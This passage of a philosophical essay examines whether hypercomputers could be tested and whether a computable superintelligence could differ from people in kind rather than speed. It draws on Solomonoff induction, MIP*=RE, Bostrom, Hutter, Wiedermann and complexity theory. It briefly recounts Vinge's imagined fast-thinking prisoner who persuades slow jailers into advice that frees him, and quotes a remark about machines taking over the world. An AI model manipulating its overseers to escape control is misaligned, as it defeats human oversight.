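The computer scientist Mike Stannett has argued that no experiment could refute hypercomputation. Ord cites his 2001 report, *Hypercomputation is experimentally irrefutable*. Stannett's argument is about whether uncomputable processes exist at all. However many measurements physicists make of a process, some uncomputable law fits them as well as a computable one does. A wrong answer can still refute the claim that a particular agent solves the halting problem.

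Davis's objection about finite output rests on the same fact. Neither argument favours one side, since no one can tell from finite data alone whether a law is computable. Chow found the argument against hypercomputers attractive but worried that it proves too much. Any finite list of correct multiplications is also the beginning of some uncomputable function, so by the same reasoning nobody could know that an ordinary computer multiplies.

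He also asked what people should conclude if a supposed hypercomputer gave them an answer that they could not check. He imagined asking it whether a program that searches for a contradiction in a very strong version of set theory ever halts. An answer of "no" might make people more confident that the theory is consistent, or more confident that the machine works, or it might do neither.

The answer "never halts" can increase confidence in both the theory and the machine. Suppose you are 90 per cent sure that the theory is consistent and 50 per cent sure that the machine works, and a broken machine is equally likely to give either answer. After "never halts", you should be 96 per cent sure of the theory and 64 per cent sure of the machine. After "halts", you should be 75 per cent sure of the theory and 17 per cent sure of the machine. "Halts" would therefore count mostly against the machine,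 unless the machine also produced the contradiction for people to inspect.

In *Re*, a message to the same mailing list, Shipman (2004) imagined a physical theory implying that some measurable constant of nature has a definable but uncomputable decimal expansion. Measuring the constant more precisely could then reveal mathematical truths that standard set theory cannot prove. In a reply also titled *Re*, Chow (2004) objected that an experiment that seemed to show that set theory is consistent might instead show that the physical theory is false.

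Ord (*Re*, 2004) imagined a machine whose answers people had used and checked for a thousand years without finding an error, and whose workings were explained by physics that had gone unchanged for just as long. He asked whether Chow would still reject its answers. Chow (*Re*, 2004) said that he would trust such a machine to some extent, but not in the way he trusts that 34 × 27 = 918, which anyone can check. Ord had argued in 2002 that a mechanical check is no more certain than the physics of whatever does the checking.

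In a further *Re* (2004), Chow partly answered his own worry about ordinary computers by distinguishing interpolation from extrapolation. A computer that works at 0, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius will probably work at 30, but it would be rash to assume that it will work at 100. Any particular multiplication is finite, so people could in principle check it directly. But a machine that solves the halting problem almost certainly involves something infinite, so trusting it means extending a physical theory to conditions that nobody can test.

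The distinction is a good one, but most of Ord's argument still holds, because he only has to show that people could reasonably believe a hypercomputer's answers, not that the answers would be as certain as arithmetic. A well-tested theory of how the agent works could justify that belief. Without such a theory, the agent's record is mainly evidence that it will keep passing the kinds of test it has already passed.

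### The alien black box

Dai (2005) describes such a case in *is induction unformalizable?* Aliens visit Earth and say that some laws of physics are uncomputable. They offer to sell black boxes that solve the halting problem, each answering one question an hour, and provide a free sample that nobody may open. Scientists test it in every way they can think of and find nothing wrong. But the artificial intelligence that protects Earth from interstellar fraud uses Solomonoff induction, which considers only computable worlds. It declares that halting oracles have zero probability and that the sample must have been right by chance.

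Dai takes this to show that Solomonoff induction does not fully capture how people learn from experience. With enough evidence, people would stop dismissing the box, but Solomonoff induction assigns it a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise.

However, a reasoner using Solomonoff's method would eventually expect the box to pass its next check, rather than attribute its past successes to luck. Suppose the reasoner sees each of the box's answers and then the result of each check. One computable hypothesis treats the answers and the checks as unrelated coin tosses. Another treats only the answers as coin tosses and predicts that every check will agree with the box. If the second hypothesis takes 200 more bits to write down, it starts with 2⁻²⁰⁰ times the weight of the first. Each successful check doubles its relative weight, so the two have equal weight after 200 checks, and after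 220 the second is about a million times more probable.

In a discussion of the same problem (Dai 2009, *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*), Yudkowsky argues that Solomonoff's method does not have to assume that the universe is computable, because its purpose is to compete with every computable way of making predictions. If people's reasoning about the box is computable, the method takes that into account too.

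The remaining part of Dai's objection concerns answers that nobody will ever check. A person might come to believe that the box is right about those too, but the reasoner only makes predictions about what it will observe. Letting the reasoner consider worlds that contain halting oracles would not remove the problem, because it would still give zero probability to devices that solve the halting problem for machines with such oracles. Dai also considered including every world that has a finite description in set theory, but this still excludes a device that can decide whether any given statement of set theory is true.

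*Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* generalises the difficulty. For any method of assigning probabilities, one can briefly describe a string to which the method gives an absurdly small probability. Intuitively, a string with such a short description deserves a higher probability, but changing the method only produces a different string with the same problem. Dai left open in 2005 whether the formal methods or people's intuitions are at fault.

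### Questioning two provers

Testers can learn more from an agent by asking follow-up questions. Leitsch and colleagues illustrate this with graphs, networks of points joined by lines. Suppose an agent claims that two graphs differ in structure, so that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The tester secretly picks one of them, shuffles its labels and asks which graph it came from. An able agent can always tell if the graphs differ, but if they have the same structure it can only guess, and its chance of answering correctly in all N rounds is 2⁻ᴺ. The tester can therefore check the claim even if she can't compare the graphs herself.

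Computer scientists call the tester the *verifier* and the agent the *prover*. A verifier can check harder claims by questioning two provers who cannot communicate, much as a detective questions two suspects separately. *RE-completeness of entangled constraint satisfaction problems* (2024) explains that the verifier can set even harder tasks if the provers share entangled particles. Measurements on these particles can agree in ways that no advance plan could produce, though the measurements cannot carry messages.

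Ji, Natarajan and colleagues (2020), in *MIP\*=RE*, proved that with two such provers a verifier can check that a program halts, however long it runs. MIP\* is the class of problems that can have their "yes" answers checked by questioning entangled provers. RE is the class in which an ordinary program can eventually confirm every "yes" answer, as it can for the halting problem. A check works like this:

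1. The verifier, an ordinary computer that can toss coins, turns the program into a game. This takes a moderate time that depends on the length of the program, not on how long it runs.
2. The verifier picks a pair of questions at random and sends one to each prover. The provers have unlimited computing power and may have agreed on a strategy beforehand.
3. Each prover sends back an answer, and the verifier applies a fixed rule to decide whether they have won.
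4. If the program halts, the provers can win every time. If it never halts, no strategy gives them even a one-half chance of winning.

If the provers win 100 games in a row, the verifier can be almost certain that the program halts, because their chance of doing so would be less than 2⁻¹⁰⁰ if it didn't.

The proof relies on *compression*, a way to replace a game with one that takes the verifier far less work. The verifier avoids sending long questions by having the provers generate their own from measurements of entangled particles, and it tests whether they do so honestly. It then uses spot checks to avoid most of the work of reading their answers. Compression preserves the difference between games that the provers can always win and games that they win less than half the time.

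In a simplified version of the construction, game n begins by running the program for n steps. If the program has halted, the provers win. Otherwise, they play a compressed version of game n + 1. If the program halts at step 1,000, the provers can win game 1,000, and therefore game 999, and so on back to game 1, which is the only one the verifier has to play. The compressed game also requires more entanglement than the original would. If the program never halts, this requirement keeps growing from game to game, so no finite amount of entanglement is enough.

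This avoids the problem with written proofs, because the verifier need not read a proof whose length depends on the running time. But winning does not show that the provers have a non-algorithmic ability, because they can find out that a program halts by running it, and then need only finite entanglement. For the slowest six-state machines, both the run and the entanglement would be far beyond what is physically possible.

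The same method cannot confirm every "never halts" answer. *The Connes Embedding Problem (2021)* explains that an ordinary computer can list strategies that use finite entanglement, approximating every such strategy as closely as one likes, and calculate how well each one does. If the provers can always win a game, the computer will eventually find a strategy that wins more than half the time. If suitable games existed for programs that never halt, this search would confirm every true "never halts" answer, which no program can do.

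### Could provers confirm that a program never halts?

The answer depends on how one describes the provers' entanglement. In the usual description, each prover measures a separate physical system. The more general *commuting-operator* description lets both measure the same system, as long as the order of their measurements makes no difference. The two descriptions are equivalent for finite systems, but not always for infinite ones.

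Under the commuting-operator description, the search runs in the opposite direction. *On the complexity of zero gap MIP* (2020) explains that a computer can calculate upper limits that get ever closer to the provers' best chance of winning, so if they cannot win half the time, it can eventually confirm this. This suggested that such provers could confirm exactly the "never halts" type of answer, which was still a conjecture in *Tracially embeddable strategies* (2023).

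Lin's preprint *MIPco = coRE* (2025) gives a proof that for every program there is a game that commuting-operator provers can win with a probability as close to 1 as they like if the program never halts, but less than half the time if it halts. Lin shows that compression also works for commuting-operator provers, and combines it with the calculation of upper limits. If the proof is correct, a verifier could confirm a "never halts" answer even when the testers' axioms could not prove it.

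However, the provers would need to be very unusual. If provers with finite entanglement could win more than half the time for every program that never halts, a computer could solve the halting problem by searching for their strategies. No computer can solve it, so for some programs the provers must use an infinite system whose behaviour no finite system can closely imitate. Nobody knows whether nature contains one. Lin notes that the two descriptions of entanglement predict different results for a known game, but its sets of questions and answers have around 10²⁰ members, too many for a practical experiment. And if Lloyd's limit holds, provers made from a finite amount of matter in a finite space could not use the strategies that some programs require.

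## Does universality leave superintelligence only speed and breadth?

If every physical process is computable, no agent, however intelligent, has an ability that no algorithm can match. Some Turing machine would give the same answers as a superintelligence, and a person with a pencil and enough paper can imitate any Turing machine. Some writers conclude that a superintelligence could only do what people can already do, but faster or on a larger scale. Others think a mind could be as different from ours as ours is from a dog's, even if all three are computable.

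### Three forms of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, but much faster. At a million times human speed, it would do about nine centuries of thinking in an eight-hour day. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, the outside world would seem very slow to such a mind, which might cope by being tiny or living in a virtual world.

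A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds that together perform far better than any existing mind or organisation. It is best at tasks that its members can split into parts and work on at the same time.

A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and much better at thinking. Bostrom compares its advantage over people to people's advantage over other animals. It could do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, but it would not have to be better or faster at the work they can do.

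The collective form adds little to the speed form. A single fast mind can do the parts of a divided task one after another, without having to pass messages between thousands of members. *Superintelligence 5* suggests that a group may still have an advantage because its members know different things and approach problems differently, but notes that a single mind could also vary its approach. It is also unclear how much extra minds help. One reader of the summary claimed that the number of significant discoveries per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000, because the scientific community cannot absorb so much work. Another thought that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. On either explanation, adding minds brings diminishing returns.

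Bostrom separates what a mind can do by itself, its *direct reach*, from what it can do by first creating something else, its *indirect reach*. The three forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach because they suit different tasks, but they have the same indirect reach because each could eventually create the other two. People have this indirect reach too if they can build any superintelligence. But minds with the same indirect reach can still differ enormously in ability. For example, Stone Age people had the indirect reach of a modern laboratory in this sense, because their descendants built one.

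The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had drawn a similar distinction two decades earlier. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he used the term *weak superhumanity* for a mind like ours that runs much faster. He thought such a mind could still be dangerous. He imagined a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly than he does. A year for the prisoner is about 32 seconds for them, and after some years of his own time he would surely come up with advice for them that would also set him free.

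*Strong superhumanity* would be more than this, though Vinge found it hard to say what. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of a dog's life. He added that it might if someone cleverly rewired the mind first. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports a similar argument by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, that a dog would never beat a decent human chess player, no matter how fast it thought.

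### The pencil-and-paper argument

People who think a superintelligence could surpass humans only in speed and scale believe that humans have passed a threshold that dogs have not. Their basic argument has three steps.

1. Suppose that a superintelligence's thinking is computable. Some Turing machine then gives the same outputs for the same inputs.
2. A person can carry out any Turing machine's rule table by rote.
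3. So a person who has the table, the inputs, and unlimited time and paper can produce everything that the superintelligence produces.

The argument is valid, and Bostrom acknowledges the point in an endnote, but it allows an extraordinary amount of time. Suppose a machine carries out 10¹⁸ steps a second. A person working at one step a second would need about 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe, to match one second of the machine's work. Someone who worked for 80 years without sleeping would complete about 2.5 billion steps, which the machine finishes in 2.5 billionths of a second. If all eight billion people could share the work perfectly, they would need four years for each second of the machine's work and about 340,000 years for each day. In practice they could not share it perfectly, because many steps depend on earlier ones.

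People also make mistakes, but correcting them only takes more time. Suppose a person gets each step wrong 5 per cent of the time, and the mistakes are independent. If she does every step 57 times and takes the majority result, the chance of getting a given step wrong falls below 10⁻²⁰. She would then probably get through all 10¹⁸ steps without an error, though it would take her about 1.8 trillion years. Someone talking to the superintelligence would have to wait that long for her to work out its reply.

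So the argument shows that people and a computable superintelligence can compute the same functions, but not that people could do what it does in any ordinary sense of "could". The same reasoning would imply that a patient ten-year-old differs from Einstein only in speed, which nobody would accept. If somebody had written down a rule table that reproduced Einstein's thinking in 1905, the child could follow it and eventually write out the theory of relativity.

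Einstein did not need anyone to give him the table, but the pencil-and-paper argument assumes that the person already has the superintelligence's program. Finding such a program may be the hardest part. In an online discussion of Bostrom's endnote, one reader imagined giving a monkey an extremely fast universal computer. The monkey would know what it wanted but not which program would get it. The reader thought a person would do better with the same computer but would still be limited by how well he could choose programs.

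### Following the rules without understanding

Even a clerk who has the right program may learn nothing by running it. If the program designs a drug, she can write out the formula without knowing what a drug is. The philosopher John Searle made this point in 1980 with a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for symbols he cannot read. Searle wanted to show that computers do not understand anything, but one can accept his point about the man without accepting that conclusion. If any mind understands the drug, it is the one the clerk is simulating, and she need not share its understanding.

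In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch makes a stronger universality argument that also covers understanding. He argues that people are universal in two ways. With notes or computers, they can compute whatever any computer can. They are also *universal explainers*, able to create and understand any explanation that any other being could. He thinks people come to understand things by guessing at explanations and criticising them, not by following someone else's instructions. So he can agree that the clerk understands nothing while she follows the table, but reply that she could put the table down, study what the program does, and eventually work out why it succeeds.

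Deutsch presents a dilemma to anyone who thinks that some explanations are beyond people. If an explanation is too long to remember or takes too much working out, computers can help, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If no amount of speed or memory would help, Deutsch thinks this amounts to saying that the world is not explicable, which is no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

His claim about speed and memory is plausible. For example, nobody has individually considered every machine covered by the proof of the fifth busy beaver value, but people understand why the deciders work.

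The charge of supernaturalism is less convincing. Wolpert's dog cannot imagine the cannery its food comes from, but the cannery is not supernatural. An explanation could likewise be natural and clear to some other mind but beyond us. Deutsch would answer that people are universal explainers and dogs are not, but that is the claim in dispute. Turing could prove that a universal machine exists because he had defined exactly what it had to imitate. Nobody has defined "explanation" precisely enough to prove that universal explainers exist, let alone that people are among them.

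On the forum LessWrong, one contributor argued for a similar threshold in learning. He suspected that a typical person's abilities are closer in kind to those of the best physically possible mind than to a honeybee's, because evolution produced a universal learner somewhere between bees and people. Some concepts are too large for anyone's working memory, but people can work around this limit with paper or computers, so a concept that no person could ever grasp is probably one that no agent could grasp. He wrote that once a mind is universal, there is no higher level for it to reach. He considered the objection that an ant's nervous system may also be a universal computer. He replied that people invented universal models of computation and can learn to use them, but nobody can teach an ant to use one.

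Several readers doubted that there is a single threshold. One asked at what IQ a person becomes a universal learner, and why ten points less would not be enough. Another said he knew people who would never understand decimal points, however long they studied. If universality of this kind comes in degrees among people, there may be higher degrees that nobody has reached.

The second reader also argued from evolution. On an evolutionary timescale, people built civilisations almost as soon as the cleverest of them could, so they are probably close to the minimum intelligence required. This is a good reason to expect a lot of room for improvement, though it does not show that there is another threshold further up. The contributor accepted that people may be the least intelligent universal learners possible, but still expected no further jump.

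Improvements in degree can also have large effects. Another reader gave the example of reducing a planner's rate of mistakes from 5 per cent to 0.000001 per cent. If every step of a plan has to go right, a planner with the 5 per cent rate completes a 100-step plan less than 1 per cent of the time, while one with the lower rate completes a million-step plan about 99 per cent of the time.

### What would make a mind more than fast?

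In their 2012 paper, Bringsjord and his colleagues used the possibility of uncomputable minds to question predictions of superintelligence. They also complained that nobody had said how superhuman intelligence would differ from human intelligence. They had searched the writings of those who expect superintelligence for "even an atom of an account of the difference" and found none. They suspected that believers were confusing intelligence with access to information combined with processing speed. Their example was machines that could read everyone's email and might prevent crimes before they happened. They wrote that such machines may well come to exist but would do nothing fundamentally new.

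In a published reply, Vinge agreed that it would be absurd to call the software of 2012 superintelligent just because it ran very fast. But he thought that most people find it hardest to accept that a computer could match a human mind at all, and that Turing's test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, is a fairly good criterion for that. A program that passed the test and then ran much faster would be weakly superhuman, so this goal is as specific as the test itself. Vinge still believed that superhuman intelligence would involve much more than this.

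His reply meets only half of the demand. It describes a definite kind of superhuman mind, but that mind is superior only in speed, which Bringsjord and his colleagues had already dismissed as irrelevant. For strong superhumanity, he offered little beyond comparisons with animals. But the lack of an account is only weak evidence against strong superhumanity, since nobody can say exactly what separates people from dogs either.

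Bringsjord does offer a precise candidate for the difference: the class of functions that a mind can compute. In a separate commentary on Chalmers's 2010 essay, he argued that ordinary artificial intelligence could never lead to minds far beyond ours, because a machine at the Turing level cannot create one above it. In *The Singularity*, his reply to the essay's critics, Chalmers points out that intelligence does not depend on computational class in this way. If people are computable, mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein all belong to the same class, and there is no reason to think anyone is near the top of it.

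The same observation weakens the universality argument. Ordinary people differ from Einstein in more than speed, and the argument's defenders cannot explain this by placing ordinary people below the threshold for universality, as they can with mice and apes. Two universal minds can therefore differ greatly in what they manage to think of.

Chalmers also rejects Bringsjord's claim that a computable machine could never create an uncomputable one. Computability theory limits only what a machine can create from its own resources and digital inputs. If nature contains uncomputable processes, a computable machine might build a device that uses them, just as human engineers might.

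### Hutter on speed and intelligence

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) asks when extra speed would count as extra intelligence. He assumes that everything in nature is computable and considers an agent that interacts with its surroundings.

| What speeds up | What changes for the agent |
|---|---|
| The agent and its surroundings equally | Nothing that it could notice without an outside clock |
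| Only the agent | It can think more about each observation, but gets less information in the time it takes to think |
| Only the surroundings | It gets more information before each action, but has less time to think about it |

Speed therefore affects an agent's decisions only relative to the pace of events around it. Hutter also suspects that limited information limits what an agent can do, however long it thinks. He asks whether, if two programs always give the same answers, the faster one is more intelligent. Speed and intelligence are not sharply separate, because many programs give better answers the longer they run. If such a program has a deadline, a faster computer will improve its decisions.

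To go further, Hutter needs a measure of intelligence. He and Shane Legg had earlier defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They gave an agent π the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2⁻ᴷ⁽ᵘ⁾ V(π, u)

where the sum covers every computable environment u. V(π, u) is the total reward that the agent can expect in u, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K(u) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates u. Simple environments therefore count most. The score depends only on what the agent does after each possible series of observations, and not on how long it takes to decide. A speed superintelligence that made the same choices as a person would get exactly the same score.

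Hutter's uncomputable agent AIXI has the highest possible score, so intelligence on this measure has an upper limit. Games have limits of the same kind. In noughts and crosses, anyone can learn a strategy that never loses, and nobody can play better. Chess also has a perfect strategy, following every possible line of play to the end, but this takes so much computation that real players can only approach it.

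No computable agent can be AIXI, but some can score arbitrarily close to it. An agent could copy AIXI's choices for the first m steps and then do anything. A finite table can specify its choices for those m steps, so the agent can be computable, and the reward it loses afterwards shrinks towards zero as m grows. But no program can produce the right table for every m, because that program would compute AIXI.

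If people were already close to the upper limit of Hutter's measure, better minds would differ from them mainly in speed and in the information available to them. People could then record what a faster mind did and understand it by playing the recording in slow motion. Hutter doubts that people are that close, but he says he cannot rule it out. Universality does not settle the question, because anyone who can follow a rule table is universal, whatever their score on the measure.

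The scale also affects how large the gap looks. Suppose a perfect chess player scores 1 and programs improve from 0.9 to 0.99 and then 0.999. These gains look small, but if we replace each score I with 1/(1 − I), the same programs score 10, 100 and 1,000, and perfection is infinitely far away. Hutter finds the original scale more natural, although he adds that in a society of nearly perfect agents, a tiny advantage might determine which of them survive.

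*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) likewise finds that one measure of intelligence can rise to infinity while another does not. It gives this as a reason to distrust time horizons for this purpose. Time horizons, a popular measure published by the research organisation METR, rate AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. A score that goes to infinity therefore does not by itself show that a mind has become different in kind.

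### Wiedermann's argument

In 2012 Jiří Wiedermann, who had developed red-green machines with van Leeuwen, argued that artificial minds cannot solve problems different in kind from those people can solve. Unusually, his argument starts by attributing more power to minds in general than Turing machines have.

1. A mind of fixed size is a finite device that turns a stream of inputs into a stream of actions.
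2. Minds also develop through learning, evolution and the use of tools. A developing mind is therefore an endless series of such devices, each of which keeps some of the states of the one before. There need not be a program that can generate the series.
3. Such a series can do exactly what a Turing machine with an endless input can do if it also receives advice, extra text that depends only on how many symbols it has read.
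4. With the right advice, the machine can solve the halting problem. For each length n, the advice identifies the program and input of that length that run longest before halting, which tells the machine how long to wait.
5. More advice makes it possible to solve more problems, so there is no upper limit to the power of possible minds.
6. Human-level minds, even with the help of computers, can go no higher than Σ₂, on the second level of the arithmetical hierarchy.
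7. A superintelligence would solve problems that the human mind cannot solve even in principle, so it would have to go beyond that level.
8. More computing power cannot achieve this, because the busy beaver function outgrows every computable increase in speed. Superintelligence in this sense is therefore out of reach, unless perhaps someone can build a computer that exploits a black hole.

The mathematics in steps 3 and 4 is sound, but it does not show that any mind has these powers. For every n, some program runs longest before halting, so the right advice exists. But we can know that it exists without knowing what it is, just as we can know that next year's lottery will have winning numbers without knowing which ones. Wiedermann concedes that his proof does not show how to obtain the advice and that nobody knows a realistic way to do so.

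He proposes step 6 as a thesis, not a theorem. It rests partly on Penrose's view of what mathematicians may be able to decide, and partly on the resemblance between red-green machines and people who keep changing their minds about a hard question. But his account of mathematical discovery suggests a lower level. He thinks mathematicians find a separate proof for each theorem by combining known results, often over generations and through chance encounters. As with the fifth busy beaver value, a blind search through formal proofs would eventually find the same proofs, so this kind of success requires no advice.

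Even if step 6 is true, step 7 does not follow. People may fall short of an upper limit on human ability. If they can compute only the computable functions, a machine with an oracle for the halting problem would exceed them in principle while staying within Σ₂, so a superintelligence in Wiedermann's sense would not have to go beyond the second level.

The argument also depends on treating advice differently in different steps. In steps 2 to 5, minds may have any advice that exists, so no mind is the most powerful possible. In step 8, artificial minds cannot have advice because nobody knows how to get it. That restriction is reasonable, but it applies equally to people. If neither people nor machines can get uncomputable advice, both are limited to computable functions, and neither can do anything in principle that the other cannot. This is the pencil-and-paper argument again, which does not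 require the arithmetical hierarchy.

Wiedermann's definition of superintelligence makes his conclusion sound much more restrictive than it is. By that definition, a machine that found cures for every disease in an afternoon would not be superintelligent if people could have found the same cures after a million years. He expects future artificial minds to solve problems substantially faster and more reliably than people do. Bostrom's quality superintelligence only has to do what people cannot do in practice, and Wiedermann's argument does not rule it out.

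## Can two minds differ in kind while both remain computable?

A quality superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would not need a non-algorithmic ability. But any advantage beyond speed needs another explanation. Computer science and logic offer several candidates, all of them differences between computable systems that faster hardware does not remove.

### Memory

Suppose a machine reads a row of round and curly brackets from left to right and has to decide whether they match. The brackets in ({}) match, but those in ({)} do not, because the round bracket closes before the curly one inside it. The machine has to remember which brackets are still open and in what order they opened.

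A machine with a fixed number of states can check that nested brackets match only up to a limited depth. With two kinds of bracket, there are 2¹⁰¹ − 1, or about 2.5 × 10³⁰, possible series of up to 100 open brackets. The machine needs a separate state for each, because if two series led to the same state, it would treat them alike even when the next brackets correctly close only one of them.

A *stack*, a pile of symbols from which the machine can take only the top one, removes the limit. The machine adds each opening bracket to the pile. For each closing bracket, it removes the top symbol and checks that the two match. The row is correct if every closing bracket matches and the pile is empty at the end. A few rules are enough for any depth of nesting, as long as the pile can grow.

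In 1956 the linguist Noam Chomsky described a hierarchy of grammars that corresponds to four kinds of machine.

| Machine | Memory | A task that simpler machines cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Finite automaton | A fixed number of states | – |
| Pushdown automaton | The same, plus a stack | Check brackets nested to any depth |
| Linear-bounded automaton | The squares that hold the input, which it can rewrite | Check whether three rows of strokes are equally long |
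| Turing machine | An unlimited tape | Confirm that a program halts, whenever it does |

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, uses this hierarchy to argue that people could not understand some of a superintelligence's decisions, even with a fully accurate explanation. People can keep about seven items in short-term memory. If a machine could keep a trillion, its memory would seem infinite to them, and they would be unable to follow it, much as a finite automaton fails on deeply nested brackets. He concedes that people and the superintelligence would be in the same class if people had infinite time.

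The analogy is weaker than this concession suggests. The hierarchy separates machines whose memory is fixed from machines whose memory can grow, and a trillion items is still a fixed memory. People can extend their memory by writing. Someone who loses track of eight open brackets in her head can check a hundred on paper, using the paper as a stack. In Chomsky's hierarchy, a person with unlimited paper therefore ranks above a superintelligence limited to its own fixed memory.

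Written notes do not make up for every mental limitation, though. *Complexity no Bar to AI* describes a hypothetical ant with billions of years and galaxies of notebooks. Even if the notebooks came to contain an understanding of human civilisation, the ant itself would not understand civilisation, just as the clerk does not understand the program she runs. A reader who can keep only a few things in mind may also miss a connection between two distant pages, even though she has access to both.

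Yampolskiy also argues that because a human mind has finitely many states, people can never fully understand minds with many more. This can't be right in general. The bracket checker's stack can be in infinitely many states, but a person can understand the checker completely because a few rules cover every state.

He has a better argument about decisions that no short rule covers. Suppose a neural network approves loans by weighing a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that mentions only the two most important facts is easy to follow but inaccurate, because the other 98 also affected the decision. A complete explanation would reproduce the network. A counting argument proves that some texts cannot be shortened without losing information, but it does not show that explanations of a superintelligence's most important decisions would be among them.

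Even an exact and checkable explanation may not give much understanding. Yampolskiy's example is a chess program that justifies sacrificing its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in 12 moves. If the opponent always has three possible replies, the proof must cover 3¹¹, or about 177,000, lines of play. A person could check any one line, and a computer could check them all, but the person might still have no idea how to find such a sacrifice.

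### Growth rates

The choice of method can matter far more than the speed of the computer. Suppose one method solves a problem of size n in n³ steps and another in 2ⁿ steps. On a computer that carries out a billion steps a second, they take the following times.

| n | n³ steps | 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | A millionth of a second | A millionth of a second |
| 50 | About a ten-thousandth of a second | 13 days |
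| 100 | A thousandth of a second | 40 trillion years |

At n = 100, the first method needs n³ steps, or a million, and the second needs 2ⁿ, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer a thousand times faster barely helps the second method. Increasing n by ten multiplies that method's work by about a thousand (2¹⁰ = 1,024), so in 13 days the faster computer could solve a problem with n = 60 instead of n = 50. With the first method, the same computer could handle problems ten times as large, because 10³ = 1,000. Discovering the n³ method is therefore very different from buying a faster machine.

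Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that such gaps are so large that we should treat them as differences in quality. He compares them to the gap between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible book of that length. Computer scientists call a method efficient if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of n, and inefficient if the number grows exponentially. Aaronson admits this is a rough guide, since 1.00000001ⁿ steps would be far fewer than n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ for any problem people are likely to meet. But the distinction provides a middle ground between small differences in speed, which depend on current technology, and the difference between finite and infinite, which leaves out most of what people care about.

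A better method may depend on a better concept. For example, anyone who can count sees immediately that 1,001 pigeons cannot fit into 1,000 holes with at most one in each. Aaronson describes giving this problem, written as a formula of elementary logic, to a standard program for testing such formulas. The program tries one arrangement after another and would need an exponential number of steps to finish. Researchers have proved that large classes of methods have the same weakness. An agent without the concept of number could not match one that can count here just by thinking faster. A program can also count, so the example does not show that people have an ability that programs lack.

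### Finding and checking

How much better methods could achieve depends partly on an unsolved problem called *P versus NP*. P is, roughly, the class of problems that a program can solve efficiently. NP is the class of problems for which a program can efficiently check a proposed solution. For example, a completed Sudoku grid is easy to check, but nobody knows an efficient method for completing grids of every size. If P equals NP, there is an efficient method for solving every problem whose solutions can be checked efficiently. Sudoku is *NP-complete*, so an efficient method for it would lead to one for every problem in NP. Almost all experts assume that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it.

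Gödel raised a version of this question in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann. He asked how fast a machine could determine whether a formula has a proof of at most n symbols. Trying every text of that length takes exponentially many steps. Gödel thought that if a machine needed only about kn or kn² steps, for a fixed number k, it could do all of mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions except choosing axioms. He reasoned that people could make n so large that, if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking about the problem further.

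Gödel considered such a machine entirely possible. Buss (2021) argues against it in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, on the grounds that discovering mathematical truths is inherently hard, even for people and machines working together. That premise is plausible, but the main evidence for it is experience with hard problems.

An agent with a practical method of this kind would be much like the superb but computable mathematician that testers could mistake for a solver of the halting problem. If P and NP are different, no computable agent, however intelligent, has an efficient method that works in every case. Aaronson sees no reason to think that people can solve NP-complete problems efficiently either. If they could, they should be able to factorise enormous numbers, but they are worse at this than computers.

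Some writers argue that a superintelligence could not get far ahead of people. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes the technologist Ramez Naam's example of a machine twice as intelligent as the team that built it. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of the mind's intelligence, the machine could design a successor only about 70 per cent as intelligent as itself, because the square root of 2 is about 70 per cent of 2. The arithmetic is right, but the example assumes that the machine gets no extra hardware and finds no better way to design minds.

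The article also points out that agents rarely need exact solutions to the hardest possible cases. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is hard in this sense, but people have used computers to find exact solutions for as many as 85,900 cities. They have also found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that is within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest. The article quotes Aaronson's similar point that machines would not have to solve every NP problem efficiently to take over the world, but would only need better imperfect methods than people have. So P versus NP may limit all computable minds, but it leaves room for large differences between them below that limit.

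### Better axioms

Differences in growth rate can be enormous, but a program can calculate how large they are. Gödel found a kind of difference that exceeds every computable function. His *speed-up theorem* of 1936 compares a system for reasoning about whole numbers with a stronger one that also has axioms about sets of numbers. It states that for any computable function f, some statement provable in both systems has a proof of some length k in the stronger one but no proof as short as f(k) in the weaker one.

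Gödel measured the length of a proof in steps and published no proof of his result. Buss (1994), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*, gave the first publicly known proof of that version. If we measure length in symbols instead, there is a short argument that goes back to Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski.

1. Let F be a consistent system that includes basic arithmetic, and let A be a true statement that F cannot prove, such as "F is consistent". Let G be F with A as an extra axiom.
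2. For any statement B, G has a short proof of "A or B", because this follows immediately from A.
3. F proves "A or B" exactly when F with the extra axiom "not A" proves B.
4. Suppose that some computable function f always gave a limit on the length of F's shortest proof of a statement, whenever F has one, from the length of a proof in G. A program could then take any B, calculate the limit for "A or B", and try every text up to that length. It would find out whether F with "not A" proves B.
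5. F with "not A" is consistent, since F does not prove A. But no program can decide, for every statement, whether a consistent system of this kind proves it. So there is no such f.

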